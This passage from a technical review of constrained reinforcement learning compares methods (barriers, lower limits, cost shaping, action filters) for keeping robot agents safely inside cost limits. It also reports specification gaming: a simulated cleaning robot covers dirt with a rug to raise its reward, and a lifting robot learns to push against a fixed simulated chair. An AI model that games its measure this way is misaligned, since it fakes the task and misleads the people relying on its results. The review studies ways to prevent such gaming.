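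- The system searches for whatever achieves its goal, so blocking one route leads it to another with the same advantages.
- There are too many similar routes for the designers to list them all.
- The designers have not fully specified what they value.

In noughts and crosses, a designer can forbid the centre square and be sure that no other move is almost the same. A robot in a busy building has far more options, and some may be almost the same as a forbidden one. Yudkowsky reports no experiments and argues by analogy with people and companies who respond to a new law by doing something nearly identical that is still legal. His main concern is with future AI systems that gain new options as they become more capable.

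*Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot built to lift people, which researchers trained in simulation to move a mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair. The training penalised the robot for losing its own balance, but the simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, so it could not tip over. The policies learned to push hard against the chair while putting the mannequin down, which would have tipped a real chair. The researchers then made the chair's simulated outline larger than the chair itself, and the real robot no longer touched the chair. No cost limit was involved, but the example shows that training can produce harmful behaviour when the simulator leaves out the harm.

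*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies a deliberately simple case in which a cleaning robot moves on a grid of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot's reward comes from a sensor that counts squares without visible dirt, so covering dirt with a rug raises the reward as much as removing it. An agent trained on this reward covered two patches and delivered no dirt to the bin.

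Osei then added a cost of 1 for each patch covered, and for any dirt the robot was still carrying at the end. For this task,

sensor's gain = dirt delivered + cost,

so the cost captures exactly the part of the sensor's gain that isn't real cleaning. An agent trained with a fixed penalty on this cost covered no dirt and delivered two patches.

The penalty may not be the only cause of the improvement, because the second agent also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The experiment used only one layout, and some of the figures are inconsistent. Both agents ended with a sensor score of 23, but Osei lists gains of 2 and 3 from what should be the same starting point.

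The experiment also does not answer the main question about cost limits, because the faulty measure was the reward. The cost was exact, since Osei had designed the task and knew every way to cheat. A direct test would be to train agents under several limits on a cost that misses some of the harm, and record the true harm separately. If the argument is right, tighter limits would shift harm to where the cost function misses it.

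### When the limit already leaves room

Running close to a limit is harmless if the designer set it low enough to allow for measurement errors and changed conditions. Suppose a robot can spend 50 steps per episode in hazards before the damage matters, and the designer sets the limit at 25. If the measured cost is 5 steps too low and the real floor adds another 10, a policy at the limit actually spends 40 steps in hazards, which is still acceptable. Pushing it further inside the limit would lose reward for little benefit. If 25 steps were the most the robot could tolerate, the same errors would cause a serious failure.

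The cost function can also include a safety margin. On the Go1 robot, As and colleagues assign a cost whenever any joint moves beyond 75 per cent of its range in either direction, so the cost begins before the joint reaches its physical stop. He and colleagues assign a cost when their robot comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, which is larger than the collision distance. Under such a rule, a policy can use its whole budget by entering the margin, without having an accident.

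A warning zone helps only if the agent stays near the edge farthest from the danger. Both cost functions add 1 per step anywhere in the zone, so a Go1 policy incurs the same cost with a joint at 76 per cent of its range as at 99 per cent, where there is almost no room for error. As and colleagues also note that the robot's legs can hit each other before any joint reaches its stop. A designer who relies on this margin therefore needs to check how deep into the zone the agent goes, as well as how many steps it spends there.

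## How can an agent be kept further inside, and at what price?

A designer who expects errors like these can keep a margin, m, between a policy's expected cost and its limit. Most ways of creating a margin give up some reward, but they differ in how much, and in how well the margin holds when estimates are poor.

### Training against a lower limit

The simplest method is to train with a limit of d − m instead of d. This lowers the highest reward achievable within the limit by about λm, where λ is the multiplier at the original limit. In the single-choice example, where λ is 0.04, lowering the limit from 25 to 20 reduces the probability of the risky option from 0.5 to 0.4 and the average reward from 2.0 to 1.8, a loss of 0.04 × 5 = 0.2.

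The best reward is a concave function of the limit, so a margin of m reduces it by at least λm, and a large margin may reduce it by much more. If the limit doesn't restrict reward, the first part of the margin doesn't reduce reward at all. In the example, the best policy has a cost of 50 when the limit is 60, so the designer could lower the limit by 10 without losing any reward.

Training with a lower limit shifts the whole cycle of costs down. The switching rule described earlier produced costs between 23 and 27 around a limit of 25. With a training limit of 23, it would produce costs between 21 and 25, and no policy would exceed the real limit. With the lagging multiplier, the cost in the small model rose 4.5 above its limit, so the training limit would need to be at least 4.5 below the real one.

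This method adds no guarantee of its own, and it works only if cost falls when the limit is lowered. In *SGPC*, cost followed the limit on PointGoal for the multiplier methods, but not on Hopper. A lower limit may also be unattainable. On the harder version of PointGoal, Sikchi and colleagues could not find a policy within the limit of 25 even when they trained the agent only to minimize cost.

A fixed margin also takes no account of how much the agent has learned. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, the method of Yu and colleagues, which overestimates cost to keep every policy within the limit, starts with a large margin and reduces it as data accumulates. It estimates the cost of each action in each state as the average observed cost plus two allowances, one for noise in the observed costs and one for uncertainty about where the action leads. The noise allowance is

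√(ln(HSAK/δ) / N),

where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state and at that time step. H is the number of steps in an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, K is the planned number of episodes, and δ here sets the probability that the guarantee fails. Four times as many tries halve this allowance.

Keeping the agent further inside the limit reduces the reward it earns during learning. The proven bound on the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples, and it doubles when the safe starting policy is half as far inside the limit. But the constants in the proof are very large. With five states and ten steps per episode, one term in the second allowance is more than 25 million divided by N − 1. The cost of a single step is at most 1, so this term alone exceeds the highest possible cost until the agent has tried the action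 over 25 million times. A practical version would need smaller allowances, which the proof would not cover.

### Log barriers

A log barrier leaves the limit unchanged but adds a penalty that grows without bound as cost approaches it. The agent maximises

J_r(π) + β log(d − J_c(π)),

where β sets the strength of the barrier. Near the limit, another unit of cost brings λ in reward and loses β/(d − J_c) through the barrier. The two are equal when

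d − J_c = β/λ.

With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.04, the best policy keeps its cost 2.5 units below the limit. In the single-choice example, it takes the risky option 45 per cent of the time, which gives a cost of 22.5 and a reward of 1.9.

The reward lost is λ times the margin, which here equals β. Concavity ensures that the loss is never more than β, whatever the task. A barrier therefore caps the price and lets the margin vary, while a lower limit fixes the margin and lets the price vary. The table compares them for a limit of 25, assuming that each unit of cost brings the same reward:

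| Reward per unit of cost | Margin, limit lowered by 2.5 | Reward lost | Margin, barrier with β = 0.1 | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The barrier leaves the thinnest margin where extra cost brings the most reward. The margin also depends on the scale of the reward, so if a designer multiplies all rewards by ten and leaves β unchanged, the margin shrinks to a tenth.

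In theory, a policy that starts inside a log barrier can never cross it, because the penalty becomes infinite at the limit. But training moves in finite steps and relies on estimated costs, so a policy can cross the limit, where the logarithm is undefined and provides no gradient to bring the policy back. IPO, which uses a log barrier, usually ended above the limit in the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues.

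### A barrier in every state

LBPO, the method of Sikchi and colleagues, applies a barrier to SDDPG's per-state allowance, ε̂, which is 1 − γ times the unused budget of the previous policy, π_B. In each state, LBPO adds the penalty

−β log(ε̂ − [Q_c(s, π(s)) − Q_c(s, π_B(s))]),

in which the square brackets contain the extra future cost of taking the new policy's action instead of the old one's. The penalty becomes infinite when this extra cost uses up the whole allowance.

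LBPO takes the gradient of the penalty at the previous policy, where the extra cost is zero, which gives the cost gradient multiplied by β/ε̂. The barrier therefore acts like a multiplier that LBPO recalculates at every update and that grows as the allowance ε̂ shrinks near the limit. With a discounted limit of 2.5, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.005, the multiplier is 0.5 at a cost of 1.5, 1 at a cost of 2.0 and 5 at a cost of 2.4.

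The policy should stop where the weight equals the reward gained per unit of cost, which gives a margin of

β / ((1 − γ)λ).

This is the β/λ rule again, with β divided by 1 − γ. Quadrupling β from 0.005 to 0.02 should quadruple the margin if λ stays the same. Sikchi and colleagues tried β values of 0.005, 0.008, 0.01 and 0.02, and found that larger ones made the agent more cautious. They used 0.005 for nine of the twelve tasks.

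LBPO broke the limit far less often than the other methods in the benchmark. On the eight Point and Car tasks, it averaged 38 per cent of the reward of an agent with no limit, compared with 47 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian and 21 per cent for CPO. LBPO's caution therefore reduced its reward compared with PPO-Lagrangian, but CPO earned less than LBPO while breaking the limit much more often.

In theory, LBPO guarantees a safe policy after every update, but the guarantee assumes a safe starting policy, exact cost predictions and a constraint that holds in every state. Sikchi and colleagues obtained their starting policies by training only to reduce cost. They note that this pretraining could itself violate constraints on a real robot, and suggest starting from a simple hand-designed controller instead.

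Another weak point is the estimate of the unused budget, which LBPO makes from 30 episodes per update. If costs varied between episodes as much as *SGPC* found on PointGoal, the standard error would be about 4. A policy with a true cost of 22 would then appear to exceed the limit of 25 in more than a fifth of updates, leaving no positive allowance for the barrier to use.

### Reshaping the trust region

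C-TRPO puts the barrier into the trust region instead of the objective. To the usual measure of how far an update changes the policy, it adds a second one, which grows without bound as the new policy's predicted cost approaches the limit. With a logarithmic barrier, this measure is

s′/s − 1 − log(s′/s),

where s is the unused budget before the update and s′ is the unused budget after it.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the current cost is 20, so s, the gap between them, is 5. An update that raises the cost to 24 has a measure of 0.81, and one that lowers it to 16 has a measure of 0.21. A change of 4 therefore uses up nearly four times as much of the trust region when it moves the cost towards the limit as when it moves it away.

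The measure depends only on the ratio of s′ to s, so each update can use at most a fixed fraction of the unused budget. If that fraction is a half, the unused budget can fall from 5 to 2.5, then 1.25, then about 0.6. The policy can get arbitrarily close to the limit, but getting closer takes more updates.

C-TRPO creates no permanent margin, because its trust region restricts how the policy changes during training but leaves the best allowed policy unchanged. In theory, it therefore doesn't reduce the final reward. The agents that ended well inside the limit on locomotion tasks may still have been approaching it when training ended. C-TRPO also relies on predicted costs to stay within the limit, and it exceeded the limit on three of four navigation tasks in the same comparison.

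### Penalties that start early

Two methods from 2025 penalise cost while the policy is still inside the limit, where an ordinary multiplier may be zero. They also keep the penalty finite, so it still works after a violation.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a log barrier of strength 1/τ until the predicted cost is within 1/τ² of the limit. From there on, the penalty is a straight line with slope τ, which continues past the limit. (They abbreviate the method to PCPO, but that is also the usual name for the older Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization.)

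Away from the limit, the method should leave a margin of 1/(τλ), which is 1.25 units with Yang and colleagues' default of τ = 20 and λ = 0.04. The penalty's slope never exceeds τ, so it cannot hold back an agent that gains more than τ in reward per unit of cost. Yang and colleagues also reward actions that reduce cost when the policy is close to the limit.

They trained agents on four locomotion tasks with six seeds and set each limit at half the cost of an agent trained without one. They then tested trained agents on ten new seeds:

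| Task | Limit | Average cost in training | Average cost on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 239.5 | 252.5 |
| Walker2d | 333 | 313.3 | 331.7 |
| Ant | 465 | 448.5 | 465.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 431.8 | 443.4 |

At the end of training, the agents were 4 to 6 per cent inside their limits. Their costs varied much less than TRPO-Lagrangian's, with confidence intervals of ±3 to ±18 compared with ±40 to ±294. On the new seeds, the average margin fell from about 16 units to 1, and two of the four averages were slightly over the limit. The cause is unclear, but training figures alone may overstate an agent's margin.

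The method also earned the highest average reward on all four tasks and on two Circle tasks, where it ended about 11 per cent inside the limit. A margin can't raise the best achievable reward, so steadier training must have produced better policies than the other methods did. Tuning may also have helped. Yang and colleagues found that the best strength for their extra reward varied between tasks and even between seeds, so they adjusted it for each setting.

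Their theory is less convincing than their results. They prove that the margin reduces reward only slightly, with the barrier contributing at most 1/τ for each limit, or 0.05 with the default. They also claim to prove that the method's total violations are lower than those of multiplier methods, by a gap that grows without bound. But that argument compares the minimum improvement they can guarantee for each method, and a higher guaranteed minimum doesn't show that the actual violations are lower.

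*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* introduces IP3O, which rewards the agent for being inside the limit. The penalty depends on the predicted residual δ:

- ηδ when δ is zero or above;
- ηα(exp(δ/α) − 1) when δ is below zero.

Inside the limit the penalty is negative, so it acts as a bonus. The bonus levels off as the policy moves further inside, so the agent gains little from extreme caution. The policy should settle where the slope of the bonus equals λ, which gives a margin of

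α log(η/λ).

With the paper's η of 20 and λ = 0.04, the margin is 0.6 for α = 0.1, 3.1 for α = 0.5 and 6.2 for α = 1. Doubling η when α is 0.5 increases the margin by only about 0.35.

The results fit this pattern. On two locomotion tasks with a limit of 25, α = 0.5 satisfied the limit best, while α = 0.1 earned more reward but often violated the limit. Raising α above 0.5 brought no significant further improvement. Agents in the navigation experiments, which used α = 0.1, also often exceeded the limit. A margin of 0.6 is far smaller than the usual errors in measuring cost.

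The paper also claims to prove that IP3O has the same best policies as the original problem whenever η is at least λ, but the single-choice example contradicts this. With η = 20 and α = 0.5, IP3O's best policy has a cost of 21.9 and a reward of 1.88, while the original problem's best policy has a cost of 25 and a reward of 2. The appendix's statement that the penalty limits the best achievable reward is more accurate.

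### Adding predicted risk to the cost

Cost shaping, which Achiam and colleagues used in CPO, also creates a margin. It adds a safety factor Δ, the predicted risk, to the cost at each step. When the shaped total is at the limit, the real cost is below the limit by the expected total of Δ. Suppose the limit is 25. A robot that spends 20 steps per episode in hazards and has a total predicted risk of 5 is at the limit with a margin of 5, while one that spends 24 steps in hazards and has a total predicted risk of 1 has a margin of only 1. The margin is therefore largest for robots that often come close to danger without entering it.

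Cost shaping also gives the agent an earlier warning. Without it, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 when the robot enters a hazard, but a shaped cost starts to rise several steps before entry, while the robot can still turn away.

Achiam and colleagues trained CPO with and without shaping and compared the real costs. Shaping brought the agents closer to meeting the limit and made up for almost all of CPO's approximation errors. Agents without shaping still nearly met the limit, so a small margin was enough on these tasks.

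How far the real cost stays below the shaped cost depends on the learned model that predicts the risk. If the model fails to predict a danger, Δ is close to zero and the margin disappears where the agent needs it. Overestimating risk makes the agent give up reward for no benefit. The prediction length also matters. With a perfect model that predicts ten steps ahead, a robot heading for a hazard adds about 10 to its total shaped cost before it enters, so a limit of 25 would allow only one or two crossings per episode.

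### Learning from safe episodes

Some agents learn only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. One approach trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action in a recording. Each step is labelled with the reward and the cost still to come in that episode. To use the agent, the designer supplies a desired reward and cost, and the network imitates recordings with similar labels.

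This is another reason agents end up near their limit. If the designer enters 25 as the desired cost, the network imitates episodes that cost about 25, even though episodes that cost 10 would also be acceptable. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that recorded episodes so close to the limit may be rare and that small errors there lead to violations.

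Their method, B2R, discards all episodes over the limit. It then adds each remaining episode's unused budget to all of that episode's cost labels. An episode with a total cost of 10 has labels that fall from 10 to 0. With a limit of 25, B2R adds 15, so the labels fall from 25 to 15. Each label is now the remaining budget, essentially the same information that Sootla and colleagues give their agents. A desired cost of 25 therefore matches every safe episode in the data.

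The table shows average results for Safety Gymnasium tasks, with cost given as a fraction of the limit. BC-Safe imitates the safe episodes without labels.

| Method | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer (original labels) | 1.06 | 0.54 |
| BC-Safe | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| B2R | 0.73 | 0.42 |

B2R earned 22 per cent less reward than the transformer with the original labels, but that transformer exceeded the limit on average. BC-Safe had nearly the same average cost as B2R, so discarding unsafe episodes probably accounts for most of B2R's margin below the limit. B2R's labels and network recovered some of the lost reward.

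B2R met the limit on 35 of 38 tasks across three benchmark families, but the designer has little control over how far below the limit the agent stays. Average cost was almost zero on two running tasks, 96 per cent of the limit on a button-pressing task, and about twice the limit on two Circle tasks with the Car robot.

Su and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that an episode stays within the limit. They assume that the agent already has a margin, meaning its predicted total cost is below the limit by a set amount, and that its prediction errors are small. The bound is weak for long episodes. If an episode has 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, and 10 units of margin remain after allowing for prediction errors, the bound guarantees only a 5 per cent chance of a safe episode. Guaranteeing 95 per cent would take a margin of about 77, three times the limit of 25.

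### Buffer zones and action filters

All of these methods control an average. Others keep the agent out of particular states, which protects single episodes as well.

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) places a buffer zone just inside a boundary that a robot must never cross, such as a maximum height for a robot arm. Within the buffer, the policy's actions must stop the robot from getting any closer to the boundary. To make this easy to check, the method makes the network's output in the buffer an affine function of the state (a linear function plus a constant). Because the buffer has flat sides, an affine function takes its extreme values at the corners. If the actions are safe at every corner, with enough margin for any curvature in the robot's response, they are safe throughout the buffer.

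The guarantee covers every episode, but only once training has succeeded, and it needs several assumptions:

- The environment is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
- The boundary is flat, meaning that a linear inequality describes it.
- The robot's actions directly control how fast it approaches the boundary.

The last assumption holds for a position limit if the robot controls its velocity, but not if it controls only its acceleration, because momentum can then carry it through the buffer even when it brakes at once. The robot gives up whatever reward was available in the buffer, since a robot that starts outside the buffer should never get past its outer edge. Bouvier and colleagues tested the method in simulation on an inverted pendulum and a seven-joint robot arm. They report that on the arm it satisfied the constraint better and earned more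 reward than the methods they compared it with.

An action filter works alongside any policy, checking each proposed action and replacing unsafe ones, often with the nearest safe action. One common type, the control barrier function, lowers the maximum speed at which a robot may approach danger as the robot gets closer. For example, a robot might be allowed to approach a wall at up to 0.5 metres per second from one metre away, but at only 5 centimetres per second from ten centimetres away. The robot can then keep getting closer but never reach the wall.

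Bouvier and colleagues point out that filters usually need an accurate model of how the robot responds to its actions. Agents that learn by trial and error usually lack one. Filters based on model predictive control can learn their model and plan several steps ahead, but they have to solve a difficult optimisation problem at every step. They also tend to be too cautious if they allow for every possible model error.

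A filter that keeps a robot out of every hazard brings the robot's average cost to 0, however high the limit is. In the single-choice example, such a filter would make the agent always choose the safe option and earn a reward of 1, when the limit allows up to 2.

A filter may also leave the policy itself unsafe. If the filter replaces a dangerous action with a safe one and the agent receives the reward for the safe one, proposing either action earns the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favor the safe proposal, and the policy could become dangerous if someone removed the filter or if the filter's model were wrong. Subtracting a small penalty from the reward for each correction would make training favor safe proposals.

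### Choosing the size of the margin

A designer can choose a margin by comparing the price of one more unit with the harm it prevents. The extra unit costs about λ in reward. It helps only if the policy's real cost would otherwise exceed the limit. If each unit above the limit does harm worth h in reward, the margin is large enough when

P(error > m) = λ/h,

where the error is the real average cost minus the measured one. Operations researchers use the same rule, known as the newsvendor rule, to decide how much stock to hold when demand is uncertain.

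The spread of the error comes from measured variability. For a policy that the designer tests over 30 episodes with a standard deviation of 22, the standard error is about 4. If differences between the simulator and reality add an independent error with a standard deviation of 3, the total is √(4² + 3²) = 5. With λ = 0.04 and a normally distributed error that averages zero, the rule gives:

| Harm per unit above the limit | Accepted chance of exceeding it | Margin | Reward lost |
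|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 6.4 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1% | 11.6 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 0.1% | 15.5 | 0.62 |

The best allowed reward at the limit is 2, and the largest margin in the table reduces it by about a third. Making the harm 100 times worse, from 0.4 to 40, makes the margin only 2.4 times as large. Halving the spread of the error would halve every margin, so more testing can improve safety with less lost reward than more caution would.

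The designer has to estimate each of these numbers. To get a rough value for λ, the designer can train agents at two limits and divide the difference in reward by the difference in cost. Rewards vary so much between training runs that several seeds are necessary. If simulated costs are consistently too low, the designer should add the average shortfall to the margin. Training data cannot supply the harm h, so the designer has to judge it for the application.

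The rule is least reliable for the most serious harms. An accepted chance of one in ten million requires a margin of 26, more than the entire limit of 25, and that figure comes from the extreme tail of a normal distribution. The episode costs in the Canary experiments had far heavier tails than a normal distribution, and errors in an average could also have heavier tails. The rule also assumes harm is proportional to the excess in average cost, which is wrong if a single bad episode can be catastrophic. In that case the designer needs a limit on single episodes or steps, or a filter, rather than a larger margin on the average.
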